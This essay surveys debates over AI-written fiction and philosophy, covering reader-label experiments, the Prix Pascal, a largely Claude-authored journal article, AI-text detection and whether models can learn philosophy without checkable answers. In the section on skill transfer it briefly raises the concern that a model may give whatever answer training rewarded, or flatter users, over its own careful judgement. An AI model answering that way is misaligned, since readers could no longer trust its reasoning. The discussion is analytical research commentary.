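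The argument explains who deserves credit, since whoever typed the one-line prompt for the copy of Ana's novel deserves almost none of the admiration that Ana does. It is less convincing about quality, because every sentence Ana chose is also in the copy. If her choices made chapter 12 moving, it is moving in the copy too.

Chiang answers that the value of art does not lie only in the object. He asked Erickson's audience to imagine a machine that makes a new and profoundly moving image at each press of a button. He thinks nobody could respond to every image with rapture, because knowing that the button is still there would make each one seem disposable. That may well be true, but the argument now depends on what viewers know about the image's origin and no longer on the number of choices made in creating it.

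### One person to another

A novel's origin matters more directly if the novel is a kind of communication. Bertram's *A note on the threat to art from AI* (2026) describes looking at Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as contemplating something that comes from human intention and struggle, and "flows from a life and its roots". The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* argues similarly that an AI text may resonate with a reader but cannot express its maker's point of view, because its maker has no intent.

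The argument is that readers value a novel partly because another person is telling them how life seemed to that person. A model has no life to report, so its novel lacks this source of value, though it can still have other merits. To show that AI can never match the best novels, one would also have to show that no novel can be among the best without this source of value, which is much harder to defend.

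A sceptic can point out that readers love books whose authors they know nothing about. Nobody knows who composed *Beowulf*, and Elena Ferrante writes under a pseudonym. But readers of *Beowulf* still know that one or more people made it, and would be astonished to learn otherwise. A stronger objection is that admiring an achievement is different from admiring its product. We admire a climber more than a helicopter passenger, though the view from the summit is the same. On this account, Ana deserves more praise even though her novel is no better.

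Whether literature needs an author who means it depends on the kind of writing. One example is Primo Levi's *If This Is a Man*, his account of surviving Auschwitz.

If a model had produced the same words, they would not be anyone's testimony, and a reader who found out would be right to feel cheated. A letter of condolence loses nearly all its value if the sender had a model write it, while a detective story loses very little. Ana's novel about her father falls in between, and it would lose more if readers had believed it was drawn from her life.

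The philosopher Jordan MacKenzie focuses on the habits around works rather than on single works. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, quotes MacKenzie's claim that AI poses "two different existential threats" to our valuing practices, and says MacKenzie's paper explains why negative judgements about AI taking over creative and caring activities are justified. A claim about practices could be true even if no individual novel were worse because AI wrote it. For example, if people stopped writing to one another because models did it better, comparing the texts would not reveal the loss.

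### Telling readers that AI wrote it

Experimenters can approximate Ana's two novels by giving people the same text with different labels. An early paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported that the labels had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated creative writing. The same three researchers then ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants and found that people consistently rated writing lower when told that AI was used, according to the abstract reprinted in *Selling Advice* (Lewis, 2026). Ratings fell by 6.2% on average (Michigan Ross, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*).

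In most of the experiments, each participant read one short text by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that AI had written it and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". The most useful experiment, described in the paper's *Online Appendix*, instead used five human stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Among 1,572 participants, saying that AI had written the story lowered its appeal score by 0.393, and saying that a person had written it using AI lowered the score by 0.390.

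The researchers tried to remove the penalty by varying the narrator's perspective, giving the AI a name and gender, and using alien and robot characters. A few of these changes seemed to work once, but none did so reliably. The penalty is also small enough for a single experiment to miss. One of the 16 experiments, with 864 participants, found no significant effect on appeal in its basic comparison, and its AI label didn't change how willing people were to give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. The penalty's small size may also explain why *Know Your Author* found no reliable effect.

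A later study varied the real author and the stated author separately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with labels that were sometimes false. On average, readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher for quality and engagement. They also rated stories higher when they were labelled as human-written, whoever had written them.

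### Bias or a fair judgement?

An AI label can lower ratings of identical words without any bias against machines, because readers can treat the label as evidence of quality. Suppose a reader who is unsure about a short text gives 80% of the weight to the text and 20% to what they expect from its author. If they expect human stories to score 5 out of 7 and AI stories 3.5, the AI label lowers their rating by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. That is 6% of the score for a story that would otherwise get 5, about the size of the average penalty.

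Readers might also be rating the text lower because they miss the human communication, which would be a reasonable answer to a question about enjoyment. The researchers found some support for this. Whenever they measured how authentic the text seemed, those ratings statistically accounted for the penalty. However, the same people gave both ratings, and someone who dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason.

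Two of the experiments make these charitable explanations less convincing. In one, the researchers asked some of the 3,590 participants to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence. If the penalty reflected the value of communication, it should have been smaller for coherence, but it didn't differ significantly. In the other, some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, which should have raised their expectations. That didn't significantly reduce the penalty, though this experiment was smaller and an AI that understands emotion might still write badly.

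The identical penalty for human-AI collaboration also looks more like a reaction to any use of AI than a careful judgement, since a person was still telling the story. But "using an AI model" is vague, and participants may have assumed that the model did most of the work. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) gave readers more detail about the help and found that ratings fell especially when AI had generated new content, so readers do seem to distinguish between kinds of help when they are told about them.

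The penalty seems to mix a legitimate preference with a mistake. It is reasonable to prefer reading Ana's novel to reading the model's copy, but a reader who finds the plot less coherent in the copy is wrong. Ratings of "appeal" or "quality" after one short text can't separate the two, and a 6% penalty on such ratings is little evidence of whether readers would come to treasure an AI novel over many years.

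### The Prix Pascal

Prizes and publishers have to act before anyone settles these questions. In October 2026 a new French award, the Prix Pascal, opened to books written with AI. Entrants submit a fiction or non-fiction manuscript in French of about 300,000 characters, along with a "seed" of about 4,000 characters that sets out the idea. They also declare which model and which prompts or agents they used. Five jurors read the manuscripts without seeing the authors' names, and the organisers planned to announce the winner in early December.

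The seed is 1.3% of the book's length, close to the 1% in Chiang's example of a hundred-word prompt. The Prix Pascal's manifesto is in effect a reply to Chiang.

 

The organisers argue that work made with AI tools still needs form, which now comes from how the author conceives and directs the work and what they choose and reject. The jury is supposed to judge those decisions. The organisers also want to include people whom poor schooling, illness or a language disorder has kept from writing, because they may have as much to tell as anyone else. That is an appeal to communication, in which the model helps one person tell their story to another.

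Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) called the timing of the prize's launch "problematic" because it came in the middle of the Orélien affair. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, called the prize a "dispiriting provocation" that could reward someone for putting a prompt into ChatGPT, and objected that AI companies train their models on stolen books. The objection about training would apply even to a masterpiece, and even if a model meant every word. The objection about prompting depends on the jury. If it reads the declared prompts closely and rejects books whose authors contributed little, the prize would apply Chiang's standard.

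Each argument about authorship suggests a different policy. If unintended text has no meaning, literary prizes should exclude it. If choices are what count, organisers need records of who made them, such as prompts and drafts. If the value lies in communication, honest labels may be enough, because readers can then decide how much the origin matters to them. The Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" logo in March 2026, which fits the last approach. In October it helped launch a charter on ethical AI use, then withdrew barely a week later after its members protested, according to Dancey-Downs.

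The philosopher Kyle van Oosterum offers a rule that avoids the question of what models mean. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) restates it as allowing a professional writer to have an AI do a writing task if and only if a human could permissibly do it. Checking facts and suggesting cuts would be allowed, but taking credit for an article that someone or something else wrote would not. The rule is useful for most disputes about assistance, though it leaves existing disagreements about human help unresolved. Publishers accept ghostwritten celebrity memoirs, for example, but few prize juries would knowingly honour a ghostwritten novel.

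The Prix Pascal's organisers also hope that judging by the same criteria every year will measure how good AI-assisted literature is. The jury would need something to compare the entries with, because, as in the Unslop contest, a winner could be just the best of a weak field, and the jurors' standards could drift over the years. Adding a few unpublished human manuscripts each year, without telling the jurors which they were, would make the results much more informative.

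## Philosophy papers written by AI and how philosophers judged them

In 2026, philosophy journals, like the literary prizes, had to decide what to do about AI authorship. In July, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Anthropic's Claude had mostly written. In August it banned such articles. The reason it gave was about philosophers' careers, not the quality of AI philosophy.

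Writing a philosophy paper involves several kinds of work, and a model may do some of them well and others badly.

### Five tasks in three pages

Edmund Gettier's "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" (1963) is three pages long and shows each kind of work clearly. Many philosophers had thought that knowing something means having a true belief and good reasons for it. In one of Gettier's examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't seem to know it.

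Gettier had to see that the definition was worth questioning, and he had to know the literature well enough to show that serious philosophers accepted it. He had to find the objection, that a reasonable belief can be true by luck, and invent an example that made the luck obvious. He also had to state a valid argument: if the definition is right, Smith knows; Smith doesn't know; so the definition is wrong. Software can check whether the argument is valid, but not whether Smith really lacks knowledge or whether the question matters.

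General chatbots have been unreliable guides to the literature. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) warned in February that they may draw on odd or even imaginary sources, and introduced a tool that two philosophers had built to do better. Philosophy is difficult for such tools because many papers are behind paywalls, abstracts follow no standard format, and authors are expected to discuss earlier work in detail, often quotation by quotation.

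The proofs of 2026 suggest that the best models are already very strong on validity. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that records the premises of each argument separately and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) offers some evidence about objections. It ranks models by how closely their judgements of philosophical arguments match those of one expert, Emery Cooper. A model loses marks when it ranks two arguments in the opposite order from Cooper. The models' ranking roughly matched their general reputations. This is encouraging, because more capable models could have done worse if companies had trained them harder to please users or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas. But judging an objection is easier than thinking of one, and agreement with a single expert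 partly reflects that expert's own views.

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, expects AI to find counterexamples on a large scale. Agents could formalize published theories, then use software to search for cases that contradict them. Strohmaier thinks this is most promising in technical areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, which applies mathematics to questions about belief and evidence. Software could generate thousands of examples of people with reasonable, true beliefs, but someone would still have to notice, as Gettier did with Smith, that one of them was a problem for the theory.

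Strohmaier also concedes to sceptics that models asked to write a whole paper tend to dwell on minor technical points, and that as of October 2026 there was no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem.

### Imitating Daniel Dennett

The best-known early experiment tested whether a model could pass for a particular philosopher, which is easier than any of these tasks. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Dennett supplied the texts, which came to about three million tokens.

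The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, such as what a self is and how people come to think they have one, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They then put the same questions to the model and collected four answers to each. They didn't choose any answer for its quality, but they threw out answers that were too short and two others, one because it described Dennett in the third person and one because it might have caused offence.

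Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The experts were right about 51% of the time, well below what the researchers had expected, and readers of philosophy blogs about 48%. Ordinary research participants, who had to say which answer came from a real philosopher, were right about 24% of the time.

The experts' 51% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and otherwise guessed would get the same score. On average, the experts picked each of the model's answers only about 12% of the time, so the model did well partly because each question included four of its answers.

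GPT-3 was primitive by today's standards, and a current model would probably do better. But the researchers called the test an indirect measure of quality. The model only had to write a paragraph that sounded like the views Dennett had spent decades working out, and a 100-word answer leaves little room for an argument to go wrong. In *What AI philosophers lack*, Chiodo (2026) replies to the experiment that AI philosophy cannot substitute for human philosophy. Someone could hold that position even if every expert had failed the test.

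### The article that Claude mostly wrote

A full journal article is far more demanding. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wrote one with Claude for *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He explained how in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post for Daily Nous in August 2026, where he compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. Goldstein supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic and approved the drafts. He also developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors and edited some of the prose, and Claude did the rest.

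Goldstein therefore still decided what to argue for. Claude wrote most of the text and did some of the arguing, but Goldstein could reject whatever didn't work. The article is good evidence that an expert and a model can produce publishable philosophy together, with the model doing most of the writing. It is much weaker evidence about what Claude could do alone, since the errors Goldstein corrected might have kept the paper from being published.

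The journal lists Goldstein as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements at the end. The article includes a report on how the two worked together. According to *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (Svensson, 2026), editor-in-chief Jason Brennan explained that the journal's publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems to be authors or co-authors.

Acceptance by a leading journal is normally strong evidence of quality, but it counts for less here because both Goldstein and Brennan described the article as an experiment (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, adds that the journal wanted to start a debate about the nature of scholarship. An editor with that aim might accept a competent AI paper even if a similar human paper would not have stood out. A single acceptance also doesn't show how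 often the method works.

According to Svensson, Goldstein's post drew more than 340 comments from philosophers who were either furious or delighted. Many complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson replies that this is hardly a new problem in philosophy. The critics knew that Claude had written the article, which may have made them harsher. But their complaint resembles Dana Moshkovitz's about the Unique Games proof. Strohmaier, too, describes reviewing a clearly AI-written computer science paper that expanded on negligible details and left important information to the appendices. Misplaced emphasis is a serious fault in philosophy, because readers who can't tell which step an argument depends on can't easily judge whether it works.

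On 24 August, less than two weeks after the post appeared, the journal banned AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained that journals both spread new knowledge and identify and give credentials to talented researchers. He wrote that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few to show who is talented.

This reason applies more strongly to a brilliant paper by Claude than to a dull one, since a brilliant paper would do more to mislead a hiring committee about the person who submitted it. The ban is therefore no evidence that the editors thought the article was bad.

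### Does philosophy pile up truths?

Goldstein defended his method by its results. "My goal is to discover new, important truths," he wrote, and he thinks using AI well increases the number discovered. If philosophy's purpose is to discover such truths, it shouldn't matter whether a person or an AI finds them.

The philosopher Dan Kaufman rejects this picture of the subject in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about every major question, such as whether we have free will, for millennia, and that nothing suggests they will ever agree on a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is closer to literature because it expresses the outlook and voice of the person who writes it, so it matters where the ideas came from.

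One commenter replied that the lack of settled answers is a selection effect, because the questions philosophy helps to settle stop being counted as philosophy. Whether matter is made of atoms and what motion is were once philosophical questions, but they moved to physics after people made enormous progress on them.

Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophy produces results even where it doesn't reach the truth. Philosophers don't know which theory of the mind is correct, but they know which objections each one faces. For instance, the possibility of a thinking computer is a problem for the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. Much philosophical work involves changing a theory slightly and seeing which objections it now survives. People can try only a few of the many combinations, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at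 this. He grants that if philosophy is an expression of the human condition, AI may be unable to do it for us.

Gettier's paper is a problem for Kaufman's view. It didn't settle what knowledge is, and few people read it for the author's voice, but anyone who defends a definition of knowledge has to deal with its example of Smith and the coins. It would have been just as hard to answer if a model had written it. Kaufman is more convincing about a philosopher like Nietzsche, whose readers want to know how the world looked to him as well as whether he was right. The case for AI authorship is strongest for papers like Gettier's, though very few papers are as good.

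### Sixteen philosophers over three years

In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Yibo Meng and three colleagues studied philosophers who, unlike Goldstein's critics, didn't know what they were reading. According to Weinberg (2026), the researchers interviewed 16 philosophy scholars over three years, long enough to see whether their opinions changed. The scholars assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions and rated their own familiarity with generative AI and its philosophical abilities.

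In the interviews, the philosophers first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and ended with a principled critique of it. They increasingly recognised that AI handled the form of philosophy well, but they also distinguished this more sharply from what they considered real philosophical thinking, which they tied to understanding, having a body and taking responsibility. But when they judged answers blind, they credited AI with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

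Meng and colleagues call this "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the philosophers' firm beliefs didn't change to match their own blind judgements. Weinberg mentions a cynical reading, that the philosophers were moving the goalposts. He also mentions the researchers' kinder reading, that the study led the philosophers to think harder about which parts of philosophy are irreducibly human. He suspects both are partly true.

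The two sets of findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a philosopher can find an answer original and still deny that the system that produced it was doing philosophy. They would conflict if the participants had said at the start that AI could never write anything original. To find out whether philosophers raise their standards once AI meets them, researchers would have to ask them at the start what would change their minds, then compare those answers with their judgments three years later.

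The study had only 16 participants, so it can't show how common this pattern is among philosophers. The models also improved a great deal over those three years as the participants got used to them, so it is hard to tell which change affected their views. Still, the blind judgements count against the common claim that AI philosophy only restates old ideas, at least in answers to set questions.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

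Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore and Elliott Thornley are running a larger test, the first AI Philosophy Competition, for essays on any philosophical topic. AI must generate most of each essay, though people may give some guidance, and entrants must report how they produced it. They could enter up to three essays by 31 October 2026. First prize is $3,000, and a further $5,000 is available for creative methods. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

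The judges are eminent philosophers, including Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Cian Dorr, Herman Cappelen and David Chalmers, who is known for his work on consciousness. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* calls the panel good but notes that it leans towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. The post jokes that departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists if the judges find AI-assisted formal epistemology as good as the real thing.

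That skew would limit what a good result could show, because essays on probability and belief would get expert scrutiny but an essay on Nietzsche might not. The winner will also have beaten only other AI entries, as in the Unslop contest. The result would be much more informative if the judges said whether they would have recommended each of the best essays to a good journal, a decision many of them will have made about human papers. Knowing that every essay is largely AI-written could still bias them in either direction.

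The methods reports should help readers judge how much a person contributed, whether by choosing among many drafts or, like Goldstein, by supplying the thesis. An essay written in a single session, without any premises from a person, would be the strongest evidence about the model's own ability.

An AI agent may have written such an essay. In *A Request from an AI* (2026), Weinberg, the editor of Daily Nous, describes an email apparently sent by an AI agent called Clips. Clips had used a DeepSeek model to write an essay of about 2,300 words, but couldn't enter it because the rules require a "human custodian" to provide a real name and email address. Weinberg wondered whether someone was pranking him, then asked Clips why it objected to the rule.

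The reply is a small sample of philosophical argument under questioning. Clips first said it didn't quite object, since a competition needs a legal person to hold the prize. It then distinguished an essay's author from its entrant, which is reasonable and applies to Goldstein's article too. But it concluded that the results would show only what an AI does "when a human vouches". That doesn't follow, because the custodian has to handle the submission and correspondence but needn't vouch for anything. It is also hard to see how adding a name could change a finished essay. Weinberg found the end of the argument muddy, and thought it might simulate people who grasp for principled objections to something they just don't like.

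### Human effort as evidence

A philosopher who could read everything might ignore who wrote it and look only at the arguments. Nobody can, and Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the authors of the Dennett experiment, bases an argument for rejecting AI-written submissions on this. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes it at length. It can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

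1. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence that a text is worth their attention before they have fully assessed it.
2. Human experts think better than language models, and their choice of words reflects knowledge they may not be aware of using.
3. Approving a model's text afterwards is a poor substitute for writing it, because it is easy to nod along to a word that is only roughly right.
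4. Journals exist partly to provide evidence that a text is worth reading.
5. So journals should reject papers that AI has written.

The argument doesn't depend on human work having any mystical value. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produces it, and he does not want a blanket ban on using language models in philosophy.

One commenter's experience supports the first two premises. The commenter had Claude continue some half-written papers and sometimes found a passage hard to follow. If a human had written the passage, the commenter would have assumed that it made sense and worked to understand it. The commenter didn't have that confidence in Claude's writing, and so wasn't sure the effort would be rewarded.

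In the same discussion, Dale Miller said that authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online. But Miller argued that publication in a journal as selective as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a person wrote the paper. Another commenter replied that papers vary widely in quality, even in top journals.

Suppose 30% of the papers that experts submit are worth reading, compared with 5% of AI-written ones, and referees accept 60% of the papers worth reading from either source. The disagreement then depends on how many poor papers referees accept, because that number determines how useful it is to know whether an expert or an AI wrote a paper.

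| Share of poor papers that referees accept | Chance that a published expert paper is worth reading | Chance that a published AI paper is worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 24% |
| 3% | 90% | 51% |
| 0.3% | 99% | 91% |

Miller is right if refereeing is extremely reliable, as in the last row. If it is only good, a reader still learns a lot from knowing that a person wrote the paper. Poor AI papers might also fool referees more often than poor human ones do. In *New* (Weinberg 2026), which announces a new series on the philosophy of AI, Lazar says AI systems can now produce a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in one attempt. If referees accepted 3% of poor human papers but 10% of poor AI ones, the comparison would be 90% against 24%.

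These figures all depend on premise 2. If AI-written submissions were as likely to be worth reading as human ones, and referees judged both equally well, authorship would make no difference. One commenter said the premise could be challenged because the newer models often seem to grasp what a writer was trying to say. Schwitzgebel's argument assumes that AI philosophy is worse, so it can't be used to show that it is, but it does give readers a good reason to act on that assumption while it remains true.

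In mathematics, authorship can stop mattering. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, asked whether an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be worth reading. Anthropic's models have since proved it, and the Lean check gives mathematicians a better reason to trust the proof than any author's reputation could. Braham also imagined AI giving a convincing answer to the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why brain processes come with experience. No checker could certify that answer, so readers would need some other reason to start reading it.

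### A human sponsor for AI papers

A named person could supply that reason. Some philosophers argue that if AI can write an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, because a journal's main purpose is to spread significant contributions to the subject. They propose that every AI paper have a human sponsor, which would limit the number of submissions, make papers quicker to evaluate and give readers someone to hold accountable.

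Careful sponsorship would answer much of Schwitzgebel's argument. Suppose 5% of AI papers are worth reading, but sponsors screen them so well that 30% of those they submit are. The difference in the table then disappears. Sponsors who approve papers uncritically would leave the figure near 5%, and they could submit papers very quickly, because a model can write a hundred in the time it takes to read one closely. Journals would probably have to limit sponsorship, for instance to one paper per person a year, which would give philosophers a strong reason to choose the best paper they could find.

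The proposal also fits Kyle van Oosterum's rule that a writer may have AI do whatever a human assistant could permissibly do. Weinberg notes that under this rule the author is still responsible for any errors, as they would be for an assistant's. A sponsor would accept that responsibility without taking credit for the writing. Goldstein's article came close to this arrangement, but he was its listed author and contributed far more than a sponsor would need to.

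Lazar's point about credentials is harder for the proposal to answer. A sponsor shows good judgement in choosing a paper, but hiring committees also want to know whether a candidate can construct an argument. The philosophers who favour sponsorship suggest that some journals could continue to publish only human authors, as some now publish only undergraduates. That would protect credentials if editors could tell which papers people had written. The same philosophers also reject the objections that AI papers would crash the academic job market and discourage people from doing philosophy.

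### What journals allow and what they can enforce

Some journals already have stricter rules. The *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations of their manuscripts, and may retract papers that break the rule (*AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines*). The journal *Ethics* doesn't accept AI as an author or co-author, but it allows AI-generated text if authors disclose which tools they used and how (Daily Nous, *Ethics Announces AI Policy*).

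Disclosure depends on authors' honesty. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cited research by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers (about 0.1%) disclosed AI assistance. The share of philosophy papers that use AI is probably far higher. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran an open-source detector called MELD on nearly 12,000 papers published from 2021 to 2026. He used the papers from before ChatGPT to set a threshold at which the detector would wrongly flag 1% of human writing. About 12% of the text in the 2026 papers scored above that threshold.

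In its developers' tests, MELD caught 99.7% of AI text at this threshold. If it does as well on philosophy, a flagged share of 12% means a true share of about 11%. But Noichl counted anything that appeared to have passed through a model, including a human argument that AI had translated or polished. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out that the estimate also changes with the detector and the threshold. The estimate suggests that philosophers' use of AI in published work is already substantial, but it provides little evidence about whether AI thought of any of the arguments.

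Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter, worried that a rule requiring human authorship would depend on pledges of honesty and editors' hunches, which would favor authors whom editors already trusted and make refereeing less anonymous. Good detectors partly answer this objection. At a journal that receives 500 human-written papers a year, Noichl's threshold would wrongly flag about five of them, which is why he used it only to estimate a total. At the error rate that Pangram reports for its own detector, one in 10,000, the journal would wrongly flag one paper every 20 years. But detectors still have trouble distinguishing a paper that AI wrote from one that AI edited, and a rule like the one at *Ethics* depends on such distinctions.

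The editors of many leading journals, including *Mind*, *Noûs* and the *Philosophical Review*, plan to discuss a common policy at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have already flooded some journals. If the AI Philosophy Competition keeps to its schedule, the editors will by then have had two months to read the winning essays.

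## Whether models can learn philosophy when answers cannot be checked

A journal can take months to decide on one philosophy paper, and its referees often disagree. The proof checker Lean can process a long proof in minutes and gives the same verdict every time. This difference might keep AI philosophy behind AI mathematics for a long time:

1. Models improve fastest on tasks where software can check their answers.
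2. Software cannot check the answers to most philosophical questions.
3. Skill gained on checkable questions carries over only partly to the rest.
4. So models will lag behind in philosophy, compared with mathematics and programming.

People often leave premise 3 unstated, but the argument fails without it. If learning to prove theorems made a model equally good at every kind of reasoning, it wouldn't matter that nobody can check answers in philosophy.

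### What a checker adds to training

Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and software gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. In a common form of this training, the software then adjusts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts slightly more probable and every token in the failed ones slightly less. Over many thousands of problems, steps that tend to lead to correct answers become more likely, even though nobody has labeled those steps. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

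Now suppose the question is whether Smith, in Gettier's example, knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The model can write eight essays, but no software can score each one 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A company could reward whichever answer most philosophers accept, but this would teach the model to agree with philosophers, and it could reward a terrible essay for reaching the popular answer.

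People could grade the essays instead. At 20 minutes per essay, grading eight essays on each of 10,000 questions would take one person about 13 years of full-time work, but a company could hire a hundred philosophers and finish in seven weeks. Cost is a smaller problem than reliability, since philosophers disagree about which essays are good and a persuasive mistake can fool them.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack proofs. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2035, but developers can test the same methods on short-range forecasts or on old ones. There is never this kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. Researchers can see which views win agreement over time, but agreement doesn't show that the views are right.

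### Are the technical areas exceptions?

The mathematical results of 2026 fit premise 1, but companies have also worked hard on mathematics. Strohmaier notes that nobody has specialised these systems for philosophical originality. So some of the present gap may come from neglect, and that part would shrink if a company tried harder.

Premise 2 has exceptions, though they are narrower than they first appear. Logic is the clearest exception, since software can determine whether a conclusion follows from formal premises. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, also involves a lot of calculation, but the calculations often don't settle the philosophical question.

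In Newcomb's problem, for instance, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. People who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000. But the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Software can confirm both calculations but can't determine which one a rational person should act on. Philosophers who favour taking both boxes already accept that they would usually end up poorer.

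The Sleeping Beauty puzzle from formal epistemology has the same difficulty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? In 1,000 simulated runs, about 500 tosses land heads, which suggests a half. But only about 500 of the roughly 1,500 wakings follow heads, which suggests a third. The simulation confirms both figures, and the dispute is about which one her confidence should match.

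Checking can still rule out combinations of views. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable. Anyone who accepted them all has to give one up, but the proof doesn't settle which. A model trained on checkable rewards could therefore become superb at finding such conflicts while still being mediocre at deciding which view to give up.

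### Could skill carry over from other subjects?

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, challenges premise 3 with an analogy to human evolution. Our ancestors evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and their descendants used it to do philosophy, even though natural selection never selected for solving Newcomb's problem. Training on mathematics and code might similarly produce a general ability to reason. Developers can also try to improve philosophical skill directly, which evolution did not do.

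The analogy depends on people having a fair amount of philosophical knowledge, or at least knowledge that nobody can verify. One example in the essay is that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. A reader commenting on Forethought, which published the essay, replied that we know this from physics, not armchair reasoning, because well-tested laws imply that nothing special happens at the edge of what we can see. On this view, people can know things they cannot check, but they still need evidence from the world. The equivalent evidence in ethics is harder to identify.

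Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent. Someone who thinks distant strangers matter as much as neighbours and someone who thinks strangers matter less can both reason flawlessly and never agree. A model that started from the wrong view might only get better at defending it. Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

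Among people, skill in one subject transfers only partly to another. Cryptographers have to be clever and extremely careful, but few journals would ask one to referee a paper on ethics. This comparison slightly underrates models, because they are also trained on writing about ethics.

Carlsmith lists mathematics, law, forecasting and literature among the subjects whose skills are useful in philosophy. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to do good philosophy eventually, but is more concerned about whether it will use that ability. A model may be able to handle a question as a careful philosopher would and still give the answer its training rewarded.

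He also doubts that every philosophical question has one correct answer. Whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments may depend partly on how we would extend our own moral concepts if we thought about it long enough. In that case, learning philosophy would be less like learning mathematics and more like growing up in a particular culture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would help AI, because we can verify what people would care about in some other situation. But philosophers usually have in mind a situation where people know all the relevant facts and make no mistakes, and nobody can put people in that situation to check.

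### Models that grade their successors

Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit's work on ethics is brilliant, though they could never have written it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a training method, the "escalating ladder", that relies on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to write. Philosophers grade a model's work until the model is somewhat better at philosophy than they are. From then on, each model grades its successor. The graders score the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. Developers could also train several models separately and trust the conclusions that they all reach.

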